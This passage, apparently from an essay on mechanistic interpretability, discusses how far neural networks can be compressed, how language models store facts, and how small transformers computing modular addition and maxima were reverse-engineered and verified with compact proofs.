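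But the straight-line fit leaves out part of training, and 0.5 nats is a large loss, as big as the gap between the invented language model and its 300-kilobyte manual. Urdshals and colleagues caution that their estimates depend on how they set up the procedure and probably differ from the true values. The results are good evidence that compressibility measures something real about a network, but they do not yet establish the smallest size in bytes to which a particular model can be compressed.

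### What a smaller file leaves to explain

Llama-3-8B can be compressed by a factor of 1.4 with no change at all, by about 3 with little average loss, and by perhaps 8 with noticeable loss if the best methods are used to round nearly all its weights to 2 bits. Most of the bits in the original file are dispensable, which refutes the claim that a network's information fills its weights. But the remaining gigabytes are thousands of times longer than a thick book. No one has compressed a capable language model to anywhere near the length of an explanation people could read, although such a compression may exist.

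Even a much smaller file might be no easier to understand. A 4-bit version of a network has the same neurons and connections as the 16-bit version and carries out the same steps with slightly different numbers, so it would not help a reader work out what a neuron is for. Rounding mostly removes digits that nobody needed to explain, though researchers who try to prove things about networks have found such noise an obstacle.

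Compression can also make a network harder to understand. Huffman coding turns the regular exponents of the weights into a stream of bits that looks random, because any remaining regularity could be compressed further. The winners of Parameter Golf saved space by running the same three layers three times, but each layer then had to do useful work at three different stages. Networks trained to use few connections tend to be easier to understand, even when they need more neurons to do the same job.

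Some of what remains after compression probably consists of facts, such as names and dates. No general rule would shorten them, but anyone could understand a list of them.

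## Facts stored in language models

Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example of knowledge that resists compression. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns carry them, and a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so people have to learn each one separately. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that people know about 30,000 object categories, and think people know far more than a few bytes about each. At only 100 bytes per category, that would come to 3 megabytes, or three thick books.

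Facts that can't be derived from anything else best support the argument that a complete explanation of a network must be long. A network that recalls such a fact must store it, so a complete explanation of the network must include it too.

### Why unrelated facts do not compress

A founding year between 1500 and 2025 has 526 possible values, so recording it takes about 9 bits. There are about 2 to the power of 9 million possible tables of a million unrelated founding years. Almost none of them can be described in appreciably fewer than 9 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes, by the same counting argument that applies to strings. In general, recording N unrelated facts, each with D equally likely values, takes N log₂ D bits.

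Regularities shorten the table, but often not by much. If half of the institutions date from 1950 or later, a code that uses this fact saves only about half a bit per entry. An entry can be left out entirely only when another fact determines it, as when everyone at a company works in the city where it has its headquarters.

### Bits of knowledge per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such facts a network can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. They chose everything at random except the working city, which follows from the employer. Together with a pronoun, these attributes allow about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, or 47.6 bits per person.

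They then trained language models with 1 million to 500 million weights on short biographies of these people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in different words. To count what a model had learned, they compared its predictions with blind guessing:

bits learned = N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss) + N × (47.6 − attribute loss).

Here N is the number of people, N₀ = 160 million is the number of possible names, and the losses are in bits per person. The facts about a million people amount to about 55 million bits, and a model with roughly 30 million weights can store them all without error.

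The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and none exceeded 2.3, whatever their depth or width. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, but putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

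Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that no network can store these facts in fewer bits than the formula gives, averaged over all the sets of people they might have generated. The code and seed that generated one particular set would be a very short description of it, but nobody has a seed that generates real-world facts such as founding years.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on random strings instead of text. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. The amount a model has memorised of a string is 704 bits minus the number of bits needed to encode the string using the model's predictions. As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights reached 25.1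 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

The two figures measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn how the sentences are worded and how to link each fact to a name so that a question could retrieve it. Morris and colleagues count every bit of every string, and their models only had to continue strings they had already seen. Those models also trained for much longer. In a dataset of 36,000 strings, each string appears more than 50,000 times under their training schedule. So 2 bits is the better estimate for usable knowledge and 3.6 for raw storage. A different training method might raise either figure.

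*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure on small models that had to memorise random labels and found only 0.78 bits per weight, so the figure of 3.6 is not universal.

Applied to Llama-3-8B, with its 8.03 billion weights and 16.1-gigabyte file, the measurements give these capacities:

| What the model stores | Bits per weight | Capacity | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
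| Random labels | 0.78 | 0.8 GB | 5% |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 1.0 GB | 6% |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2.0 GB | 12.5% |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 22.5% |

Even a model full of facts would therefore use only about an eighth of its file to store them. But that eighth is 2 gigabytes, as much text as 2,000 thick books, and no theory of the network would make the part of the explanation that lists those facts much shorter.

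No one knows how full real models are. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion weights, but this is a rough guess. In their experiments, rounding a full model's weights to 4 bits cut its capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. The same rounding barely raises Llama-3-8B's average loss. Llama may be well short of full, or the rounding may erase rare facts that have little effect on the average.

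There is also evidence from large models that facts are harder to compress than skills. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested language models on 1,400 questions, many about obscure matters such as when a little-known institution was founded. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size; the estimated gain of 0.13 percentage points a month is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A gain of 1.3 points a month would have matched the rate at which small models have caught up with large ones on reasoning tests.

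Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model missed and a less capable one answered correctly, so some of the correlation with size comes from how the questions were selected. This objection applies less to the comparison over time.

### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

These measurements show how much a network can store, but not how it retrieves a fact. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Given a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model could name the sport of 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

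Each layer of such a model has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each token separately. The team tracked down the main steps by disabling parts of the model and checking whether it still gave the right sport:

1. Attention in the first two layers brings "Michael" and "Jordan" together at the last token of the name.
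2. The MLPs of five early layers turn this combination into a pattern of activity that contains the sport. A simple weighted sum of the activity is enough to read it off.
3. Attention in later layers carries the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

The team could remove much of the rest of the early network with little effect on the result. But the five MLPs contain about 50,000 neurons, and the team got stuck there.

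The researchers tested two simple accounts of how the model gets from a name to a sport. In the first, individual neurons recognise a full name and point directly to the sport. This failed because the neurons that contributed most directly to the answer were already receiving a combined signal from earlier neurons. In the second, the first few MLPs scramble each name into a pattern unlike that of any other name, and later MLPs look up the sport for each pattern. If the scrambling were complete, nobody could read the sport from the intermediate activity any better than by guessing, but readings became steadily more accurate from one layer to the next. Weaker versions of this account may be true, but the researchers found them very hard to confirm or refute. They gave up after six or seven person-months.

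Google DeepMind suggests that the failure may have occurred because there was nothing to find. When a network solves a problem by a general method, its intermediate steps should represent something useful, such as an edge in a picture. But knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. For such facts, the only properties that matter are ones like "is LeBron James". One can always describe a neuron in these terms, for example as giving 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and add up the neurons' outputs to get the answer. But this only describes each neuron, and their sum, as a lookup table.

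The team therefore recommended treating the early layers as a table that turns names into facts, and studying how later layers use the facts. They saw the result as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering an entire network, but still thought partial explanations could be useful.

The list of sports has some pattern, since some surnames hint at the sport. The team compares such cases to English plurals, where adding *-s* usually works but speakers have to memorise *children*. To the extent that a rule exists, researchers can hope to find it inside the network.

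The length of the explanation here depends on what it has to explain. A list of 1,500 athletes' sports takes about 300 bytes if the reader already has the names in order. It reproduces the model's correct answers exactly but doesn't explain how the roughly 260 million weights in the five MLPs produce them. Those weights also store many other facts, and the team acknowledged that studying only 1,500 may have made the mechanism harder to explain.

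### A short mechanism and a long table

A long table can be easy to understand. Anyone who knows that a telephone directory lists names alphabetically can use it without memorising it. Similarly, an explanation of a network could consist of a short account of how the network looks up facts and a long table of the facts it stores, which people would consult only when they needed an entry. The table could be shorter if readers had an encyclopedia, because the explanation could refer to it and list only the facts that the network lacks or gets wrong.

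Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying compact principles that describe how a system learns. The directory comparison instead requires a compact principle for how the trained network retrieves what it has learned, and *Fact Finding* failed to supply one.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, have since shown what such a principle could look like. They build an MLP that stores facts by formula instead of training it. Each fact i pairs a key kᵢ, the pattern of activity for a name, with a value vᵢ, the pattern for the answer. For a query z, the output is approximately

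v₁(k₁·z)² + v₂(k₂·z)² + v₃(k₃·z)² + …,

where k·z is large when the query resembles the key. The matching fact dominates the sum, and all the others add a little interference. With F facts, patterns of d numbers and m neurons, the margin by which the right answer wins is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

where C is a constant and the keys and values point in random directions. The number of weights is proportional to md, so it needs to grow only as fast as F log F. No method of storage can do better than that, apart from a constant factor. The interference matters because attention delivers slightly inaccurate queries, and a fact with a thin margin is then lost.

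So a network can store facts about as compactly as possible and still have a mechanism that can be described in one line, which undermines the suspicion that efficient storage must be unintelligible. But Garcia and colleagues have not shown that Pythia works this way. Their short algebraic proof that any MLP can be rewritten as a memory of this general form applies equally to an MLP that has memorised nothing. Their best construction needs six to ten times as many weights as a trained MLP that stores the same facts, so trained MLPs must use something that the formula leaves out.

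Consulting the table also requires knowing what to look up. Someone can find out what a model has stored about an athlete by asking it, but the model may also have memorised a response to an arbitrary string of characters, and nobody would find that entry without trying the string. Looking up entries on demand is therefore little help to someone who must make sure that a model contains nothing dangerous.

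### How far facts are separate from each other and from skills

Garcia and colleagues tested whether some facts in a language model can be changed without disturbing the others. They used a small one-layer model trained on invented facts about books and their authors. They changed a tenth of the facts, then scored the result on whether the model learned the new facts, including when questions were rephrased, and retained the unchanged ones. The best existing method they tried, AlphaEdit, adjusts the model's current weights and scored 0.55 out of 1. Replacing the whole MLP with a new one that stored the revised facts scored 0.999 and barely affected the model's predictions of other text.

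The facts were therefore entangled with one another in the weights, but they could be removed and replaced as a group. This was possible because the researchers fixed the fact-storing MLP in advance and trained the rest of the model around it. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that facts can be separated from the rest of the model in this way. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without MLPs stored just as many of the facts repeated often in training, so attention layers can store facts too.

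Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the boundary between facts and skills in OLMo-2, an ordinarily trained model with 7 billion weights. They measured how sharply the loss rises, averaged over a large amount of text, when the weights shift in a given direction. Directions that many inputs rely on have a strong effect on this average. Those that matter only for one memorised passage or another hardly affect it. The researchers removed the directions with little effect from the MLPs of three layers and tested what the model could still do:

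| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Logical reasoning evidently doesn't depend much on the weights that hold memorised text. This supports the division into mechanism and table, but the separation is incomplete. The model kept most facts after the operation, especially common ones such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent. It also became about 0.18 nats per token worse at predicting ordinary text.

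Arithmetic fits the division between memorisation and reasoning worst. The edit damaged arithmetic but spared reasoning, even though the rules of arithmetic take only a few lines to state. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised its sums or calculated them with mechanisms that few other tasks use.

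## Modular addition: a network that reduces to a formula

A network has to memorise most athletes' sports one by one, but a single rule covers every case of modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because a clock drops multiples of 12. Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, so 100 + 50 = 37 modulo 113.

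*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned addition modulo 113. It provides the strongest evidence so far that a trained network can have an explanation thousands of times shorter than its weights.

The network reads three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. The published sizes of its parts imply about 227,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 rounds of training. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

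### How the network adds

The trained network works with angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The first weights turn each number n into the pair cos(wn), sin(wn), which is a point on a circle. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. The network does this for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For the cosine, the identity is cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
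3. The last weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer c, and add up the results over the five frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where each αₖ is a constant. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1.

For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, the number 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1, which add up to 210.3. The right answer, 37, also lies at 210.3 degrees. But 45 lies at 207.1, and the cosine of the difference is 0.998, so this frequency alone barely separates 45 from 37. The other frequencies separate them more clearly. The table shows the values for the right answer and two wrong ones, with every αₖ set to 1.

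| Frequency | Answer 37 | Answer 45 | Answer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

No other wrong answer scores higher than 53 does. The score depends only on a + b − c, so the same margin holds for all 12,769 sums, and the formula never gives a wrong answer.

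### Evidence for the formula

The formula could add correctly even if the network did not use it, so Nanda and colleagues looked for its parts inside the network. Only six frequencies were strong in the first weights, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The last weights used the neurons' activity along ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of the five frequencies. The cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variance in activity along each direction.

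They also altered the network. Keeping only the activity along those ten directions halved the loss, while removing that activity raised the loss to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats of random guessing. Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same procedure with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

Replacing the network's scores with the best-fitting sum of five cosines lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This supports the formula, but also shows that the network does not match it exactly. The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the scores, and the remaining 5 percent makes the network very slightly worse at its task.

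The account also didn't explain how the several hundred neurons in the MLP layer produce a cosine of the summed angle. Each neuron adds up its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the layer and what comes out, but their evidence that it produces the cosine came from running it on every pair of inputs, which is a brute-force explanation.

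### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a second way to add on a circle. They called the procedure above the clock. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines of the two inputs, which attention can do because it multiplies one signal by another. They trained networks to add modulo 59 with attention fixed at a constant value, so that attention could only add.

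These networks take the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 1, of 11 and 2, and of 10 and 3 all lie on one line through the centre, and all three pairs add up to 1. The midpoint of 8 and 5, another such pair, lies on the same line beyond the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so a network can find the sum by working out which thin pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in, hence "pizza". In symbols, the midpoint is

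cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

and the resulting score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). The extra factor is a weakness. If the two numbers lie opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do on a clock, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

When Zhong and colleagues restricted a constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula explained 75 percent. Networks with more freedom to use attention tended to use the clock formula, though wider networks switched to it only with more attention. Two networks with the same training data and perfect accuracy can therefore need different explanations.

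Many of their networks had neither. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and at most 12 percent of the deeper ones did. Some others arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their criterion was strict, so some of the excluded networks may still use a version of the same trigonometry. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a consistent finding across studies of modular addition.

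### The middle layer as a sum of rectangles

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the middle layer of a pizza network for addition modulo 59 turns half the summed angle, which the midpoint supplies, into the whole angle.

Nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency. A neuron i has an input phase φᵢ, the angle at which it responds most strongly, up to sign, and an output phase, which is almost exactly 2φᵢ. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, the neuron adds to the score of answer c an amount proportional to

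ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] × cos(wc + 2φᵢ).

Now line up the neurons of one frequency by phase, from −π to π. Each contributes a rectangle, whose height is the expression above and whose width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. Adding up the neurons means adding up these areas, which is how one estimates the area under a curve. With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral with an exact value:

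∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the cosine that the last step needs. No single neuron computes it, but their errors largely cancel.

Yip and colleagues also used the integral to bound the error without running the layer on every input. They split ReLU into a linear half, which they could summarise separately, and an absolute-value half. In the absolute-value half, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance d from the point where a rectangle touches it, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. The sum of these maximum differences, plus a small allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, bounds the error for all a, b and c.

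| Frequency | Actual relative error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A limit of 1 would be worthless, because an explanation that always predicted zero would meet it. These limits are lower, but they are still ten or more times the actual error, and errors that large could change some answers. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to not fully understanding how gaps and overlaps between the rectangles compensate for each other.

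Computing the limit takes far less work than running the layer on all 3,481 pairs, which requires about 228 million multiplications (3,481 × 512 × 128). The number of steps needed to compute the limit grows only with the number of neurons plus p, which is 571 here, though each step involves several operations. Yip and colleagues measure how far an explanation compresses a network by how much computation it takes to check the explanation.

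In 100 of the 151 trained networks, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82 percent of them. The account therefore fits most of the networks, but not all.

The formula also had to get longer. When Yip and colleagues fitted the complete scores of their main network, the pizza formula did worse than the clock formula (R² of 0.86 against 0.98), even though the network had constant attention. They traced this to a second, weaker signal in each neuron, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This signal favours the right answer when the two inputs lie nearly opposite each other, which is where the pizza formula fails. Zhong and colleagues had tested one circle at a time, which removes the signal. Part of what the pizza formula left unexplained was therefore a pattern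 nobody had yet identified.

### One procedure or several

Two later studies by overlapping teams argue that the clock and the pizza are not really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one in every group. In the worked sum, frequency 14 allows 37, 45 and 53, frequency 35 rules out 45, and frequency 52 counts against 53.

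McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this closely. The number of weights grows at least in proportion to the modulus, because every number needs its own entry. The formula therefore becomes shorter relative to the network as the modulus grows.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the neurons in 703 trained networks. The inputs formed a flat disc, as the pizza predicts, and the disc was almost the same in networks with ordinary attention and those with constant attention. They found the same pattern in one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock.

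There is strong evidence that the two designs feed similar signals to their neurons. But Zhong and colleagues had distinguished them mainly by their outputs, and a pizza network with the extra signal at double frequency can produce clock-like outputs. This may explain much of the disagreement. The disc is harder to reconcile with the report by Nanda and colleagues that two of their network's four attention heads compute products of sines and cosines. Both sides accept that the network uses angles at a few frequencies, but they disagree about how it adds them.

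*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the pattern comes from. In a simpler network without attention, each neuron starts training with a mix of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and with the best-matched phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead constructs a network without training, setting every weight directly from cosines with random phases, and proves that the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as neurons are added.

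### How much shorter the formula is

The original network's 227,000 weights take up about 900 kilobytes at four bytes each. The formula, with its five frequencies and five constants, fits in fewer than 200 characters of a common programming language that has a cosine function, making it more than 4,000 times shorter. The program "add a and b and take the remainder" is shorter still and gives the same answers, but it doesn't predict the network's scores or intermediate steps.

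A more detailed explanation has to be longer. The network that He and colleagues studied adds modulo 23 and has 512 neurons with 46 weights each. They found that a cosine curve fits each neuron's weights almost perfectly and that the neurons' magnitudes are nearly equal, so a frequency and a phase are enough to describe each neuron. This description replaces about 23,600 weights with about 1,000 numbers. It is shorter than the weights by a factor of 23 rather than 4,000, but it approximates every weight.

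The five-cosine formula does not show which neurons serve which frequency, or why 79 of the 512 neurons in the original network are not well described by a single frequency. It also leaves 5 percent of the variance in the scores unexplained. These omissions do not affect which answer scores highest, but reproducing the exact scores would require a longer description.

### What made the reduction possible

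Addition modulo 113 has no exceptions to memorise. Training also removed what the network had memorised early on, because weight decay favoured the general method. Weight decay steadily pushes a network towards smaller weights, and Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some similar pressure. After 1,400 rounds of training, the main network had just as many weights, but the same formula would not have described it, because it had memorised its training pairs and failed on the rest.

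The researchers also knew which mathematics to try. Addition modulo p goes round in a circle, and the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, is the standard tool for such patterns. For multiplication modulo 113, earlier analyses found that networks appeared to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of using the transform for addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so two of them can be multiplied by adding their exponents. When the numbers are rearranged by exponent, a few frequencies again suffice. A network can therefore look incompressible because nobody has yet described it in the right terms.

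It is less clear how far the method extends beyond circular arithmetic. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single frequencies and matching phases in a generalised form of modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the trigonometric account to other operations, including composing permutations (reorderings of a list). But McCracken and colleagues report that a later team found that networks trained under identical conditions sort permutations into groups instead.

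Ordinary language has no comparable symmetry to guide the search for a formula, and nobody can run a language model on every possible input to check a proposed one. Nanda and colleagues warned that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks, and that even this small network had taken a lot of manual work to analyze.

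## Finding the largest number: explanations that a machine can check

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network answers correctly at least a certain share of the time, so that they can check the explanation without running the network on every input. They grade the explanation by how large that share is and how little work it takes to check the proof. The error limits that Yip and colleagues computed for the integral in modular addition come from the same line of work.

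### How an explanation becomes a proof

Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is an argument on paper that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

C(weights) ≤ share of all inputs that the network gets right.

The argument on paper is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that C performs. The time researchers spend finding the proof does not count.

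Anyone can write two such proofs without understanding the network. One is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. The other is to note that accuracy can't be below zero, which takes no computation but isn't a useful guarantee. Running an accurate network on half the inputs takes half the computation and guarantees an accuracy of about 50 percent. An explanation has to guarantee a higher accuracy than these methods do with the same amount of computation.

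A proof is a stricter test of an explanation than the usual experiments. To check that part of a network is unimportant, researchers normally set it to zero or to its average value and see whether the network still works. A proof has to hold even if the unexplained part takes the values that would do the most damage.

On episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, in 2025, Jason Gross said that proofs would be a good target for automated interpretability. When one language model labels another's neurons, it is hard to tell how far to trust the labels, but a short proof of high accuracy is much harder to fake.

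### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and its published dimensions imply 8,320 weights. They trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and the networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy across all possible inputs.

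The networks attend to the largest number and copy it. A number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. With the input 10, 50, 30, 20, nearly all the attention goes to the 50. With 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 still gets most of it, about 53 percent. The copying works for numbers from about 7 upwards, and only 2,401 inputs consist entirely of smaller numbers. A third path carries the last number directly to the output but contributes almost nothing.

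This explanation takes one sentence, and the usual experiments support it. The proofs test how much accuracy it can guarantee.

### Brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs

Gross and colleagues applied 102 proof strategies to all 151 networks. One is brute force, and another is cubic, meaning that the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (64 here). The other 100 are sub-cubic variants, whose work grows more slowly. The table gives averages for some of them.

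| Proof | Operations to check it | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, attention matrices never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

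The researchers' estimate for brute force may be too high. By a direct count, one run of such a small network takes about 65,000 operations, so the total would be nearer 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Even then, brute force would take over 30,000 times as many operations as the cubic proof. With the same number of operations as the cubic proof, brute force could check only about 500 inputs, and so guarantee an accuracy of only 0.003 percent.

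The cubic proof replaces each input with simpler ones that keep its largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number. For example, it replaces 12, 50, 31, 20 with inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. Attention forms a weighted average, so the effect of the original input lies between the effects of the simpler ones. If the network gets all the simpler inputs right, it must get the original right too. That leaves at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers to check, along with how often the third one occurs. The proof also assumes the worst possible order, which weakens the result only slightly because position hardly affects these networks.

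According to Gross, this proof needs only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and it treats everything else as error. Its advantage over checking every input grows quickly with the length of the input. For 20 numbers instead of four, there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, but the cubic proof would take only roughly 25 times as long, because its work grows with the square of the length.

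The sub-cubic proofs cannot go through every combination of three numbers, so they must use more of the explanation. Attention to a number depends on its size and hardly at all on which number comes last. A proof can therefore group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the whole group.

Assuming the worst separately for each part of the network can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of the second part into the first before taking any minimums. This gives the correct total of 10 in the example, and it raises the guarantee in their proofs from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

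### Why the guarantees collapse

Such a network's attention fits in a 64-by-64 table that lists how strongly each possible last number attends to every number. If the last number made no difference, all the rows would be identical, with attention rising from small numbers to large ones. A table like this has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row.

The real tables come very close to this. In the network researchers studied most closely, the first singular value is about 7,440 and the second is under 15. At most 32 singular values can be nonzero, so the first accounts for over 99.98 percent of the table's squared size. Gross recalled that replacing the table with its rank-one part slightly improved the network's accuracy.

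A proof must still show that the small remainder does no harm. The table is the product of four weight matrices, and this network is small enough that a computer can multiply them and measure the remainder. The shortest proofs skip that multiplication because it would make them too long. They simplify each matrix separately, then bound the combined effect of what the four simplifications leave out.

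Suppose every leftover entry is +1 or −1 in some tiny unit. Each entry of the product is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, most terms cancel, and the sum typically has a magnitude of around 181. If a proof cannot rule out that all the signs agree, it has to allow for a magnitude of 32,768, which is 181 times as large.

Something similar happened with the real networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices separately and assumed that the leftovers combine in the worst possible way, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Better bounds give a guarantee of 31.6 percent without multiplying out the attention matrices. Another variant simplifies the direct path from the last number to the output, and its guarantee is only 0.0003 percent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

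Gross thinks multiplying out the matrices would be computationally feasible even in a large network. However, most large networks have nonlinear steps such as ReLU between their matrices, so the matrices cannot simply be multiplied together. Working out how the leftover terms interact then takes about as much work as running the network on every input.

Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless noise and suspect that there is often no short reason why they don't build up from layer to layer. This lengthens complete explanations in a way the coin-flip examples did not suggest. A reader can ignore a million coin flips that make no difference, but proving that they make no difference may take as long as going through them.

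Better explanations do give better proofs. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks whose attention tables were closer to rank one, though the strongest of these trends had an R² of only 0.41. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that compose permutations. Compared with the older explanations, a new one gave shorter proofs that guaranteed higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for explanations from any source, because it measures accuracy and simplicity together. But the method measures simplicity by how quickly a computer can check the proof, and a quickly checked proof may still be hard for a person to follow.

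### What an explanation has to be shorter than

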